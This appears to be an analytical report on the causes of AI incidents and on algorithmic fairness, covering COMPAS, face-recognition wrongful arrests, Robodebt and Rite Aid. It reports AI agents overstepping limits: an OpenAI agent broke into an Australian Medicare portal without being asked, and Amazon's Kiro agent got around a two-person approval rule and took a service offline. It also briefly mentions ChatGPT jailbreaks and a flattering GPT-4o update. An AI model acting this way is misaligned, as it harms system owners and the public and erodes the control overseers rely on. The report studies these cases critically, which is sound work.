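In the first 41 incidents, 51 percent of all labels were marked potential rather than known, and each incident had an average of 3.78 technical failures. On the database's page, the most common known failure is "generalization failure" (68 incidents), which means that a model performs badly in situations unlike its training data. The most common potential failure is "limited dataset" (26 incidents), which is not among the five most common known failures. It seems that annotators often suspect a problem with the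 training data but can seldom confirm it.

### Six ways for harm to happen

Hoffmann, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies incidents by which of six mechanisms produced the harm. The harm is intentional in the first three rows of the table and unintentional in the rest.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
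|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | "Nudify" apps make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system built for other purposes | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities with ElevenLabs' voice generator |
| Attack on the system | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Users wrote prompts that got ChatGPT past its safeguards and made it produce violent text |
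| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | The Arkansas program miscalculated hours of care |
| Failure of human oversight | The people who should catch errors let them through | Reviewers confirmed a voice-matching program's false accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does damage in the place where it is used | Starbucks' scheduling program gave staff irregular hours at short notice |

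Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from a non-random set of more than 200 incidents, then checked them on 200 randomly chosen incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI failure contributed to 89 of these. In 48 others, Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer had built a harmful system or a user had misused a harmless one, because outsiders usually can't see which model a tool runs on.

The line between intended and unintended harm is also uncertain. Some companies don't bother to consider who might get hurt, while others know and carry on. Judging them properly would require access to their internal decisions, so Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. This is a fair rule for an outsider, but it partly explains why most incidents in the sample count as unintentional.

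"AI failure" is also closer to a description than an explanation, since it means that the system gave bad results. Hoffmann infers that either the available tests could not have caught the problem or the people in charge did not run them properly, and an incident report rarely shows which.

### Trusting the machine too much

The voice-matching program in the table belonged to ETS, an American testing company whose English test the British government accepted from immigrants applying for visas. ETS used the program to find people who had paid someone else to take the test. If it flagged a recording, two employees had to agree before ETS declared the result invalid. Hoffmann reports that the program flagged 97 percent of recordings over three years. That rate should have made anyone suspicious of the program, but the employees declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest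 questionable. The government cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

Automation bias and anchoring were probably both involved. Automation bias is the tendency to regard a machine's output as more objective than it is. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, which in this case came from the program. Such biases are much easier to detect across thousands of decisions than in a single one, but nobody at ETS seems to have looked at the decisions together.

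*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 incidents, describes a similar case in which a shop's face-recognition system mistook a woman for a banned shoplifter. She showed staff three forms of photo identification, and they still told her to leave. The study found few cases of over-trust, but readers can easily miss one when a report says only that "the system" made a mistake.

Apparent over-trust sometimes has another cause. NarxCare, an American program, gives patients a score for their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker tells doctors to treat the score as information and make up their own minds. But many states require doctors to consult the program, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the score, and patients in severe pain go without medication. These doctors may not trust the score at all. Teaching them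 to be more sceptical would not help, because they would still fear the consequences of ignoring it.

Drivers of partly automated cars can be in a similar position. American road safety investigators found many crashes in which the car handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Inattention may have contributed, but even an attentive driver would have had little time to react.

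### Causes that researchers infer

In *AI systems' negative social impact and factors*, Ahmad, Stigholt and colleagues (2026) studied 28 systems, from Amazon's recruitment tool to China's social credit system. The factors they list are unrepresentative data, biased proxies, existing prejudice, problems with facial recognition, weak protection against manipulation, and inappropriate use of AI. They also include a row for systems whose cause they could not determine.

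Ahmad and colleagues say they took each cause from their sources where the sources gave one, and otherwise inferred it from similar systems. The Apple credit card shows how this can go wrong. Customers accused it of favouring men, and the study lists a biased proxy as the factor because one might have been involved. But New York's financial regulator, which had obtained the lender's data, reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, so the study may have named a cause for a breach that did not happen.

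The most common factor, inappropriate use of AI, is different in kind because it is a moral judgment that nobody should have built the system, or at least not for that purpose. That judgment may well be right about a program that claims to recognise criminals by their faces, but it does not explain why the developer built the program or why the program made a particular mistake.

### Are most breaches organisational?

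*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* examines 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, taken from the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers read the reports separately, met weekly to settle disagreements, and sorted the causes into five categories.

| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 | A social media company trains a model on users' data without proper consent |
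| Human | 69 | Students make fake nude pictures of classmates |
| Technical | 25 | A chatbot falsely accuses a journalist of serious crimes |
| Developer | 10 | A developer builds a tool that takes constant screenshots of people's computers |
| Governmental | 8 | A country has no law that deals with deepfakes |
| None stated | 15 | |

The numbers add up to 244 because some incidents have causes in more than one category. Organisational causes occur in 58 percent of the incidents and technical ones in 12 percent. The study's authors conclude that poor decisions by organisations and violations of the law cause many incidents. One can set out the argument for a general version of this claim in steps:

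1. A condition is a contributing cause if the breach would not have happened without it, or would have been less likely or less serious.
2. Organisations decide whether to use a system, whom to use it on, who checks the results and what happens to complaints.
3. In most recorded breaches, a different decision on one of these points would have prevented the breach or reduced the damage.
4. Therefore, most breaches have an organisational contributing cause.

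The first premise is a definition, and the second is hard to dispute. Wang and colleagues, who studied 695 failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), provide some support for the third. They found that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on how much it may do before a person steps in. In one of their cases, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights, got around a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. It could not have done this with narrower access rights.

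But the third premise is almost trivially true. Every deployed system is in use because someone decided to use it, so a different decision would always have prevented the breach. The premise is informative only if it is limited to decisions a reasonable organisation would have made with what it knew at the time. The Arkansas case still meets this narrower premise, because the complaints had come in. It is less clear whether a company could reasonably have prevented one false statement among millions of chatbot conversations.

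Even then, most breaches could also have a technical cause, as in Arkansas. Claiming that breaches are organisational *rather than* technical requires a way to weigh causes against each other, which a count of how often each occurs does not provide.

Some of the 117 organisational causes are also doubtful as causes. The largest group is a lack of informed consent or transparency. If a company trains a model on private messages without asking, the missing consent makes this a breach of privacy but does not explain why the company did it. "Legal non-compliance" has the same problem, since it comes close to describing the breach itself rather than its cause. The human causes include the public's lack of trust in AI. In an example from South Korea, opposition from over 56,000 parents delayed the introduction of AI textbooks. The parents' distrust explains the controversy, but it did not cause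 a breach.

A more general objection is that outsiders can see policies more easily than code. Anyone can read a company's terms of service or a regulator's decision to fine it, while training data and test results usually stay inside the company. Someone who classifies incidents from public reports will therefore find organisational causes even where a technical fault was just as important. The study acknowledges part of this problem when it says that it could not fully untangle the internal decisions and management practices behind the incidents.

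That admission also weakens the objection, because it means that outsiders miss organisational causes too. They often see the wrong output itself most clearly, which can bias a count towards technical causes. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, an automated process using the MIT scheme named AI as the main cause of 699 incidents, humans as the main cause of 281, and something else for 8. That puts AI at 71 percent, compared with 12 percent for technical causes in the study of 202 incidents. The two figures come from different collections and answer different questions. The MIT scheme records which single entity the reports present as the main cause, and organisations are not among the choices. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) even makes the opposite complaint about earlier research, that much of it concentrates on technical failures.

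The modest conclusion, that organisations' decisions contribute to most breaches, is probably true. The evidence doesn't show that they matter more than technical faults.

### Evidence for a cause

A press report is usually good evidence that something happened but weak evidence of why, because the reporter may have only the affected person's account and a statement from the company. Fifteen of the 202 incident reports gave no cause.

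An audit by outsiders is better, because auditors can change what they put into a system and see what comes out. Hoffmann describes an audit of Amazon's search and recommendations during the coronavirus pandemic. It found that Amazon ranked misleading products above accurate ones in searches about vaccines, and recommended more misleading products to users who had already interacted with them. Such tests can establish what a system responds to, but not why the company designed it that way or whether anyone there knew.

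An inquiry that can compel documents and testimony can answer these questions. Investigators can read the warnings managers received and question those managers under oath about how they responded. Such inquiries are rare and slow, and witnesses have reasons to protect themselves, but there is usually no better evidence about an organisation's decisions.

The best evidence for the cause of a technical fault is a repair that works. Engineers remove the suspected cause and check whether the fault disappears, which tests the counterfactual directly. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI soon withdrew the update and the problem subsided, which is strong evidence that something in the update had caused it. But the update contained several changes, and withdrawing them all together could not show which ones mattered. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation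 that the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have done damage in combination.

A failed repair is also evidence about the cause. In five of the 202 incidents, developers tried to delete false information or correct a system's behaviour, but the problem came back after a while, so whatever they had removed was not the whole cause.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly figures. The scheme divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

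Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaged over the whole year, the A$26,000 in earnings comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. People received a debt notice if they could not disprove such a calculation, which sometimes required payslips that were years old. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

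Journalists and welfare lawyers had identified the fault by early 2017. They needed no special access to see that averages are wrong for people with irregular incomes, but they could not see how the government had come to adopt the method. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, could demand the files and question ministers and officials. The commission, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, published its report in July 2023.

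The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way did not fit the law. The 2015 proposal to cabinet ministers did not mention the averaging and stated that no change in the law was necessary. In 2018, an outside law firm's draft opinion was also unfavourable, and the department never had it finalised.

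These documents show that the main contributing cause was that people who knew of the legal problem let the scheme go ahead or kept the problem from others. Without this evidence, one could have believed that officials had made a statistical mistake. The difference also matters for responsibility, since ignoring a warning is worse than never having received one.

Robodebt may not belong in a record of AI incidents, although the AI Incident Database includes it as Incident 57. The scheme used no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division. The European definition of AI, which the study of 202 incidents also uses, requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and a fixed rule written by officials hardly meets that requirement.

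The difference doesn't matter to someone who received a false debt notice. Automation was also a contributing cause. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before, but the scheme removed much of the checking by staff and made it possible to send huge numbers of notices. The case belongs in a study of automated decisions, but it should not count as evidence about the causes of machine learning failures. A system this simple has little technology that could go wrong, so including many such cases would inflate the share of organisational causes.

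### An agent breaks into a government portal

Unlike Robodebt's software, which did only what people had told it to do, an OpenAI agent did something in June 2026 that apparently nobody had asked for. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the agent was working on a health research task when it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. It may also have compromised three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

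At least three conditions pass the counterfactual test. The portal had a security weakness, OpenAI had let the agent connect to outside systems, and the agent exploited the weakness instead of stopping at the public files. The breach would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. The test cannot show which was the most important.

The agent's conduct is an unusual cause that doesn't fit Hoffmann's mechanisms well. Nobody appears to have designed or misused the agent to do harm. "AI failure" is the closest mechanism, but the agent did not fail the way the Arkansas program did, since getting into the portal took some skill. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) use a more suitable scheme in *The Agent Incident Registry*, recording whether an agent acted itself, was attacked, or produced something on which a person then acted. The agent acted in 380 of their 487 records, but they flagged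 113 records as debatable on this point, so who acted is often unclear. They also warn against using the registry to estimate causal effects.

Calling the agent's conduct a cause does not make the agent responsible. If a dog slips its lead and bites a postman, the dog's behaviour is a cause of the injury, but the owner is responsible. OpenAI is in the owner's position here, because it built the agent and was running it.

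The agent's conduct does not fully explain the breach either. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's own errors as the most immediate cause of an incident, but trace those errors back to how developers trained and set up the agent and to the task, tools and information it had. Investigators need the agent's activity logs and documentation of the system to find out which of these factors mattered. Public incident databases rarely include such material, and in this case OpenAI holds most of it.

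It is also unclear whether the agent was deployed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, which suggests that the agent was still being tested. But the portal was real, and the Australian government had not agreed to take part in a test.

OpenAI did not tell the government about the agent's 18 June access until 10 September, 84 days later, when it emailed a public inbox. An official read the email the next day, but according to Bot Mutiny the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government, based on emails and text messages. These delays came after the access, so they cannot have caused it, but they could have made its consequences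 worse. OpenAI's silence may also be a breach of transparency, with its own causes.

OpenAI could test how far the agent's conduct depended on its circumstances by building a copy of the portal. It could give the agent the same task and access several times, and then change one condition at a time, such as the wording of the task or the limits on where the agent may go. If the agent broke in under almost any instructions, its training would be the more likely explanation. If one clearer instruction stopped it, the more likely explanation would be the way OpenAI had set up the task.

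## Fairness: when a system's errors fall more heavily on one group

The Arkansas program miscalculated people's hours of home care. Whether it was also unfair depends partly on whether its errors fell mostly on one group. The best-documented disputes over unequal errors concern COMPAS, which scores American defendants on their risk of committing another crime, and the face recognition software that police and shops use to identify suspects.

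### Accuracy, equal errors and equal scores

Suppose a bank has a program that predicts which borrowers will default, and tests it on 100 borrowers in each of two towns, Northam and Southam. In each town, 50 of them later default. The program is wrong about 20 people per town, so its accuracy (the share of predictions that are right) is 80 percent in both. But in Northam all 20 are reliable borrowers it flagged as bad risks, while in Southam all 20 are defaulters it missed.

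The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom a system wrongly flags. In Northam it is 40 percent, or 20 of the 50 reliable borrowers, and in Southam it is zero. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses. It is zero in Northam and 40 percent in Southam. Fairness as equal error rates requires both rates to be the same for the two groups.

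Fairness as equal meaning of a score requires that a result be equally good evidence about everyone who gets it. One measure of this is positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who turn out to have the trait. In Northam, the program flagged 70 people and 50 of them defaulted, a PPV of 71 percent. In Southam, it flagged 30 people and all of them defaulted, a PPV of 100 percent. The program fails both tests of fairness even though it is equally accurate in the two towns.

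Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines more exactly what it takes for a score to mean the same thing in each group. A score is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the trait being predicted. It satisfies predictive parity if the PPV, the share of people above a chosen cutoff who have the trait, is the same for each group. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity because the members of one group who pass the cutoff may score further above it than those of the other. Some researchers also use statistical parity, which requires a system to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova considers this sensible for hiring but hard to justify for predicting crime.

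### COMPAS in Broward County

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, opened with two people from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gave a high risk score to Brisha Borden, a Black teenager who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. It gave a low score to Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery who had shoplifted some tools. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. Any imperfect program will make errors like these about both Black and white defendants, so the case against COMPAS depends on the investigation's statistics.

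ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* draws on the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. It keeps only the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the program turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10 using a formula its developer keeps secret. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

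The reporters then searched court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years for an offence that led to a jail booking, which left out traffic tickets and missed court dates. For their main comparison, they grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk".

That comparison covered 7,214 people, but it included 998 reoffenders too many. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had kept people with less than two years of records if police had rearrested them but dropped the rest. The table shows ProPublica's results and Barenstein's corrected ones.

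| | Black defendants | White defendants | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 | 3,139 | 2,132 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| PPV of a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% | 62% | 69% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a higher-risk label. White defendants who did have a new arrest were far more likely than Black ones to have a low-risk label. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The sampling mistake doesn't affect these differences, because the false positive rate depends only on people with no new arrest, and the reoffenders included by mistake had much the same scores as the other reoffenders.

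Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS (now called Equivant), replied that its scores meant much the same for both groups. Of the defendants labelled higher-risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again, a small difference that, if anything, favours Black defendants. Other critics of ProPublica tested COMPAS for calibration and found that it passed. Barenstein's correction slightly weakens Northpointe's reply, because it widens the gap between the two arrest rates from four to six percentage points. It also shows that nearly half of the people labelled higher-risk had no new arrest within two years, which neither side had noticed.

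Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates persisted with a cutoff of 7, which addresses some critics' objection that a medium score was too low to count as high risk. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap either. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before any adjustment, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

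### Why both kinds of fairness could not hold

ProPublica and Northpointe had both read the same table correctly. Chouldechova showed that, for an imperfect program, equal PPVs and different rearrest rates make equal error rates impossible. The proof needs four quantities for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
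- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program does not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program flags anyway.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, four of every ten flags are wrong, or two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

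FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for two groups of 1,000 people each. The first group has a base rate of 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the program correctly flags 300 of them. Because the PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags. It therefore also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. The second group has a base rate of 0.3, so the program correctly flags 180 of 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.17.

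Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate of reoffending. While the base rates differ, no adjustment of the program can make all three quantities equal across the groups, unless it never wrongly flags anyone or never catches anyone.

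The identity allows a smaller gap than the one in Broward County. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates accounts for a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which adds a factor of 1.38, and its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants reduces the product by a factor of 0.85. A more accurate program would also shrink the gap. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the invented example would be 0.10 and about 0.04.

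It also doesn't determine which kind of fairness to relax. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping PPVs equal would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70 percent, so the program would miss most of those who reoffend. Letting the PPVs differ a little makes many more combinations of error rates possible. Using a different cutoff for each group is one way to do this, but two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race.

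Sam Corbett-Davies and other critics of ProPublica made a more basic argument against comparing false positive rates. If more people in one group are at high risk, applying one cutoff to everyone's true risk will produce unequal false positive rates, even though nobody is treated differently because of race. This is a good argument, and it means a gap in error rates isn't enough to prove an ethical breach. But the argument assumes that the program measures true risk well, and COMPAS gets about a third of its predictions wrong.

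How much the gap matters also depends on what a court does with the label. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If the label added twelve months in custody, ProPublica's rates would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend spent about two and a half months longer in custody, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. If the label instead led to a place in a job training scheme, the same errors would give Black defendants more help.

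### An arrest is not a crime

Everyone in the dispute measured reoffending by new arrests, because nobody has a record of all new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Many people counted as false positives may therefore have reoffended without being caught. If police are also more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, policing accounts for part of the difference in base rates, and therefore for part of the conflict between the two kinds of fairness.

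*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reports limited evidence that unequal policing has little influence on arrests for violent crime. There is strong evidence that it influences arrests for drug offences. In surveys, white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often.

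Fogliato and colleagues tested whether COMPAS would look fairer if the true rates of reoffending were equal. They assumed that the records of Black defendants were right and that another 12 percent of white defendants had reoffended without an arrest, which is enough to equalise the rates. Applied to ProPublica's table, their formulas put the actual false positive rate for white defendants between 5 and 29 percent and the false negative rate between 37 and 60 percent, depending on the scores of these hidden reoffenders. The corresponding rates for Black defendants are 45 and 28 percent. Both gaps would remain across these ranges, and they found that under most assumptions the disparities would be larger than the recorded ones.

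The objection weakens both sides' arguments because it undermines the claim that the higher base rate excuses the error rates and also means that nobody knows the real error rates. The calculation shows how far the results could shift, but it doesn't establish which of the possible figures is true.

### Reanalyses from 2025 and 2026

Whether Northpointe's claim that a score means the same thing for Black and white defendants holds also depends on how long researchers follow them. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, tracked roughly 10,000 Broward County defendants and compared how soon police rearrested Black and white people in the same risk category. They found no significant difference at first, but one appeared in the low-risk category after about nine months. It persisted when they compared only people with identical scores.

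ProPublica's two-year table shows a hint of this. Among people with low scores, police rearrested 35 percent of the Black defendants and 29 percent of the white ones. By that measure COMPAS underestimated the risk of Black defendants, which is the opposite of what ProPublica's headline suggested. Han and colleagues think unequal access to housing, jobs and social support may explain the difference. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could also explain it, since Han and colleagues measure rearrest too.

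*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) tests whether race itself raises a person's score. It uses three statistical methods that compare Black defendants with otherwise similar people, for example by matching them on age and criminal history. Black defendants' scores were 12 to 19 percent higher, and Hispanic defendants' scores were 5 to 9 percent higher.

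The COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race, so any such effect has to work through other answers. The estimates are causal only if the data include everything else that influences the score. The questionnaire has over 130 questions, and ProPublica's data contain few of the answers. Two defendants who match on age and record may have given quite different answers about their jobs or friends, and those differences could explain some of the gap.

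Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that AI amplifies bias, based on a model they trained themselves on ProPublica's data. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to count as high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. COMPAS may behave the same way, but its secret formula prevents a direct test.

When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai forced their model to label equal shares of each group as high risk, its measured accuracy fell by 31 percent for Black defendants and by 4.5 percent for others. They argue that this isn't a real loss, because the data used to measure accuracy was biased. They may be right, but showing that the adjusted model predicts crime better would require a reliable record of who commits crimes, and they accept that none exists.

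### Audits of face recognition

Researchers can check a face recognition program's answers by testing it on photos of people whose identity is known. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified gender in 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst was wrong about 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. All three companies soon released new versions with much smaller gaps.

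In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition, which is a different task from guessing gender. They ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photos from police, visa, immigration and border records. When an algorithm judged whether two photos showed the same person, it often produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Several algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matter.

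Police, by contrast, usually search a whole database for one face. In these searches NIST found the most false matches for African American women, though not with every algorithm, and the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. These results are now out of date for particular products. NIST continuously tests new algorithms and publishes their false match rates by sex, age and region of birth, and the leading algorithms make far fewer errors than those of 2019. Error rates still differ between groups, and the differences vary so much from one algorithm to the next that no single figure describes face recognition as a whole.

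Even a small false match rate matters when the database is large. Suppose police search for a woman whose photo is not in their database, which holds a million women from each of two ethnic groups. If the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 women of the first group, the search produces about ten innocent suspects from that group. If the error rate is ten times higher for the second group, it produces about a hundred from the second group. NIST also uses mostly fairly good photos, while a detective may have only a blurred still from a shop camera.

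### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches, in the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States after a false face match. Software had matched a shop's video to his old driving licence photo, and a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft had then picked him from a set of photos police provided. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone.

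By the summer of 2023, six people had reported false accusations based on face matches, and all six were Black. That is consistent with the audits, but calculating an error rate would require the number of searches for suspects of each group and the number of wrong results, including those that police discarded. American police forces do not systematically publish these figures. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

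Police arrested Robert Dillon, the man in that report, in 2023 over an attempted child abduction at a fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Software had matched his photo to an image of the suspect, though his alibi put him over 300 miles from the scene. He was later cleared, and he sued in June 2026. Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, reports a new allegation from an amended complaint that Dillon's lawyers proposed at the end of November. Police allegedly also had face searches that contradicted the match and a search of licence plate records that found no trace of his vehicles, but did not tell the judge who signed the arrest warrant about either.

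A 93 percent match score measures how similar the software finds two images, not the chance that the police have the right man. A stranger who looks much like the culprit can score highly. The chance that the match is correct also depends on whether the culprit is in the database.

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent six months in jail after software linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports her allegation that police arrested her based on the match without corroborating it. She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, a sum reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). In early December, the city asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s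 $10 million suit* (2026). No court has yet ruled on her claims or on Dillon's.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, for now, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and because the ruling decided only a question of law, Osorio still has to prove his account.

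According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy allowed face matches only as leads. In each of these cases the software seems to have picked out the wrong person, and officers then allegedly failed to discover the mistake. Avoiding either failure would probably have prevented the arrest. The wrong match is relevant to whether the software errs more often about some groups, but the missing check is a fault of the police that a perfectly even-handed algorithm would not have corrected.

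A check also adds little if it repeats the software's comparison. The program searches for people who look like the suspect, so a witness or detective who compares the same two faces may well make the same mistake, even without the excessive trust in machines that misled the staff at ETS. An alibi, a phone record or a bank receipt is better evidence because it doesn't depend on appearance.

The damage can also continue after the case ends. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes a 38-year-old man, called Nick in the story, whom the Jacksonville sheriff's officers wrongly arrested. The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court order temporarily separated him from his daughter. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed remained.

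### Rite Aid

Shops also act on face matches, and no judge has to approve what they do next. From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other trouble. Each match sent an alert to employees' phones. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused the company of using the technology unfairly. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. The FTC's allegations came from an investigation, but no court tested them.

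According to the complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. Within five days, one photo on the watchlist set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country, more than one person could plausibly have caused. Staff followed customers, searched them, publicly accused them or called the police. In one store, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

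The FTC blamed the software's errors partly on Rite Aid, which had put blurry pictures from security cameras and phones on its watchlist. The company allegedly didn't test the system's accuracy before using it, didn't track false matches afterwards, and gave staff little training about them. If it had counted them, it would have noticed the 900 false alerts quickly, whatever caused them.

The FTC said Rite Aid's face recognition system was more likely to produce false matches in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. Rite Aid also used the system more in some areas than others. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group. Customers in those areas would have faced more false accusations even if the software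 had been equally accurate for everyone. An audit of the algorithm alone would not have found this disparity, because it came from Rite Aid's choice of where to put the cameras.

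## Fairness: when a system learns from a biased stand-in

A system can be equally accurate for every group and still treat one of them unfairly, because accuracy measures only how well its predictions match certain records. Suppose an employer wants a program that finds applicants who will do good work. Nobody can measure the quality of their work in advance, so the developer uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

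If the program predicts how long people will stay in the job, it may reject people with chronic illnesses who would have done excellent work. If its inputs include how far applicants live from the office, it may mostly reject members of one ethnic group in a segregated city. If it learns from the employer's past hiring decisions, it will copy the judgment of managers who seldom hired anyone over 50. In each case, tests against the employer's own records might find that the program is equally accurate for all groups.

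### Direct and indirect discrimination

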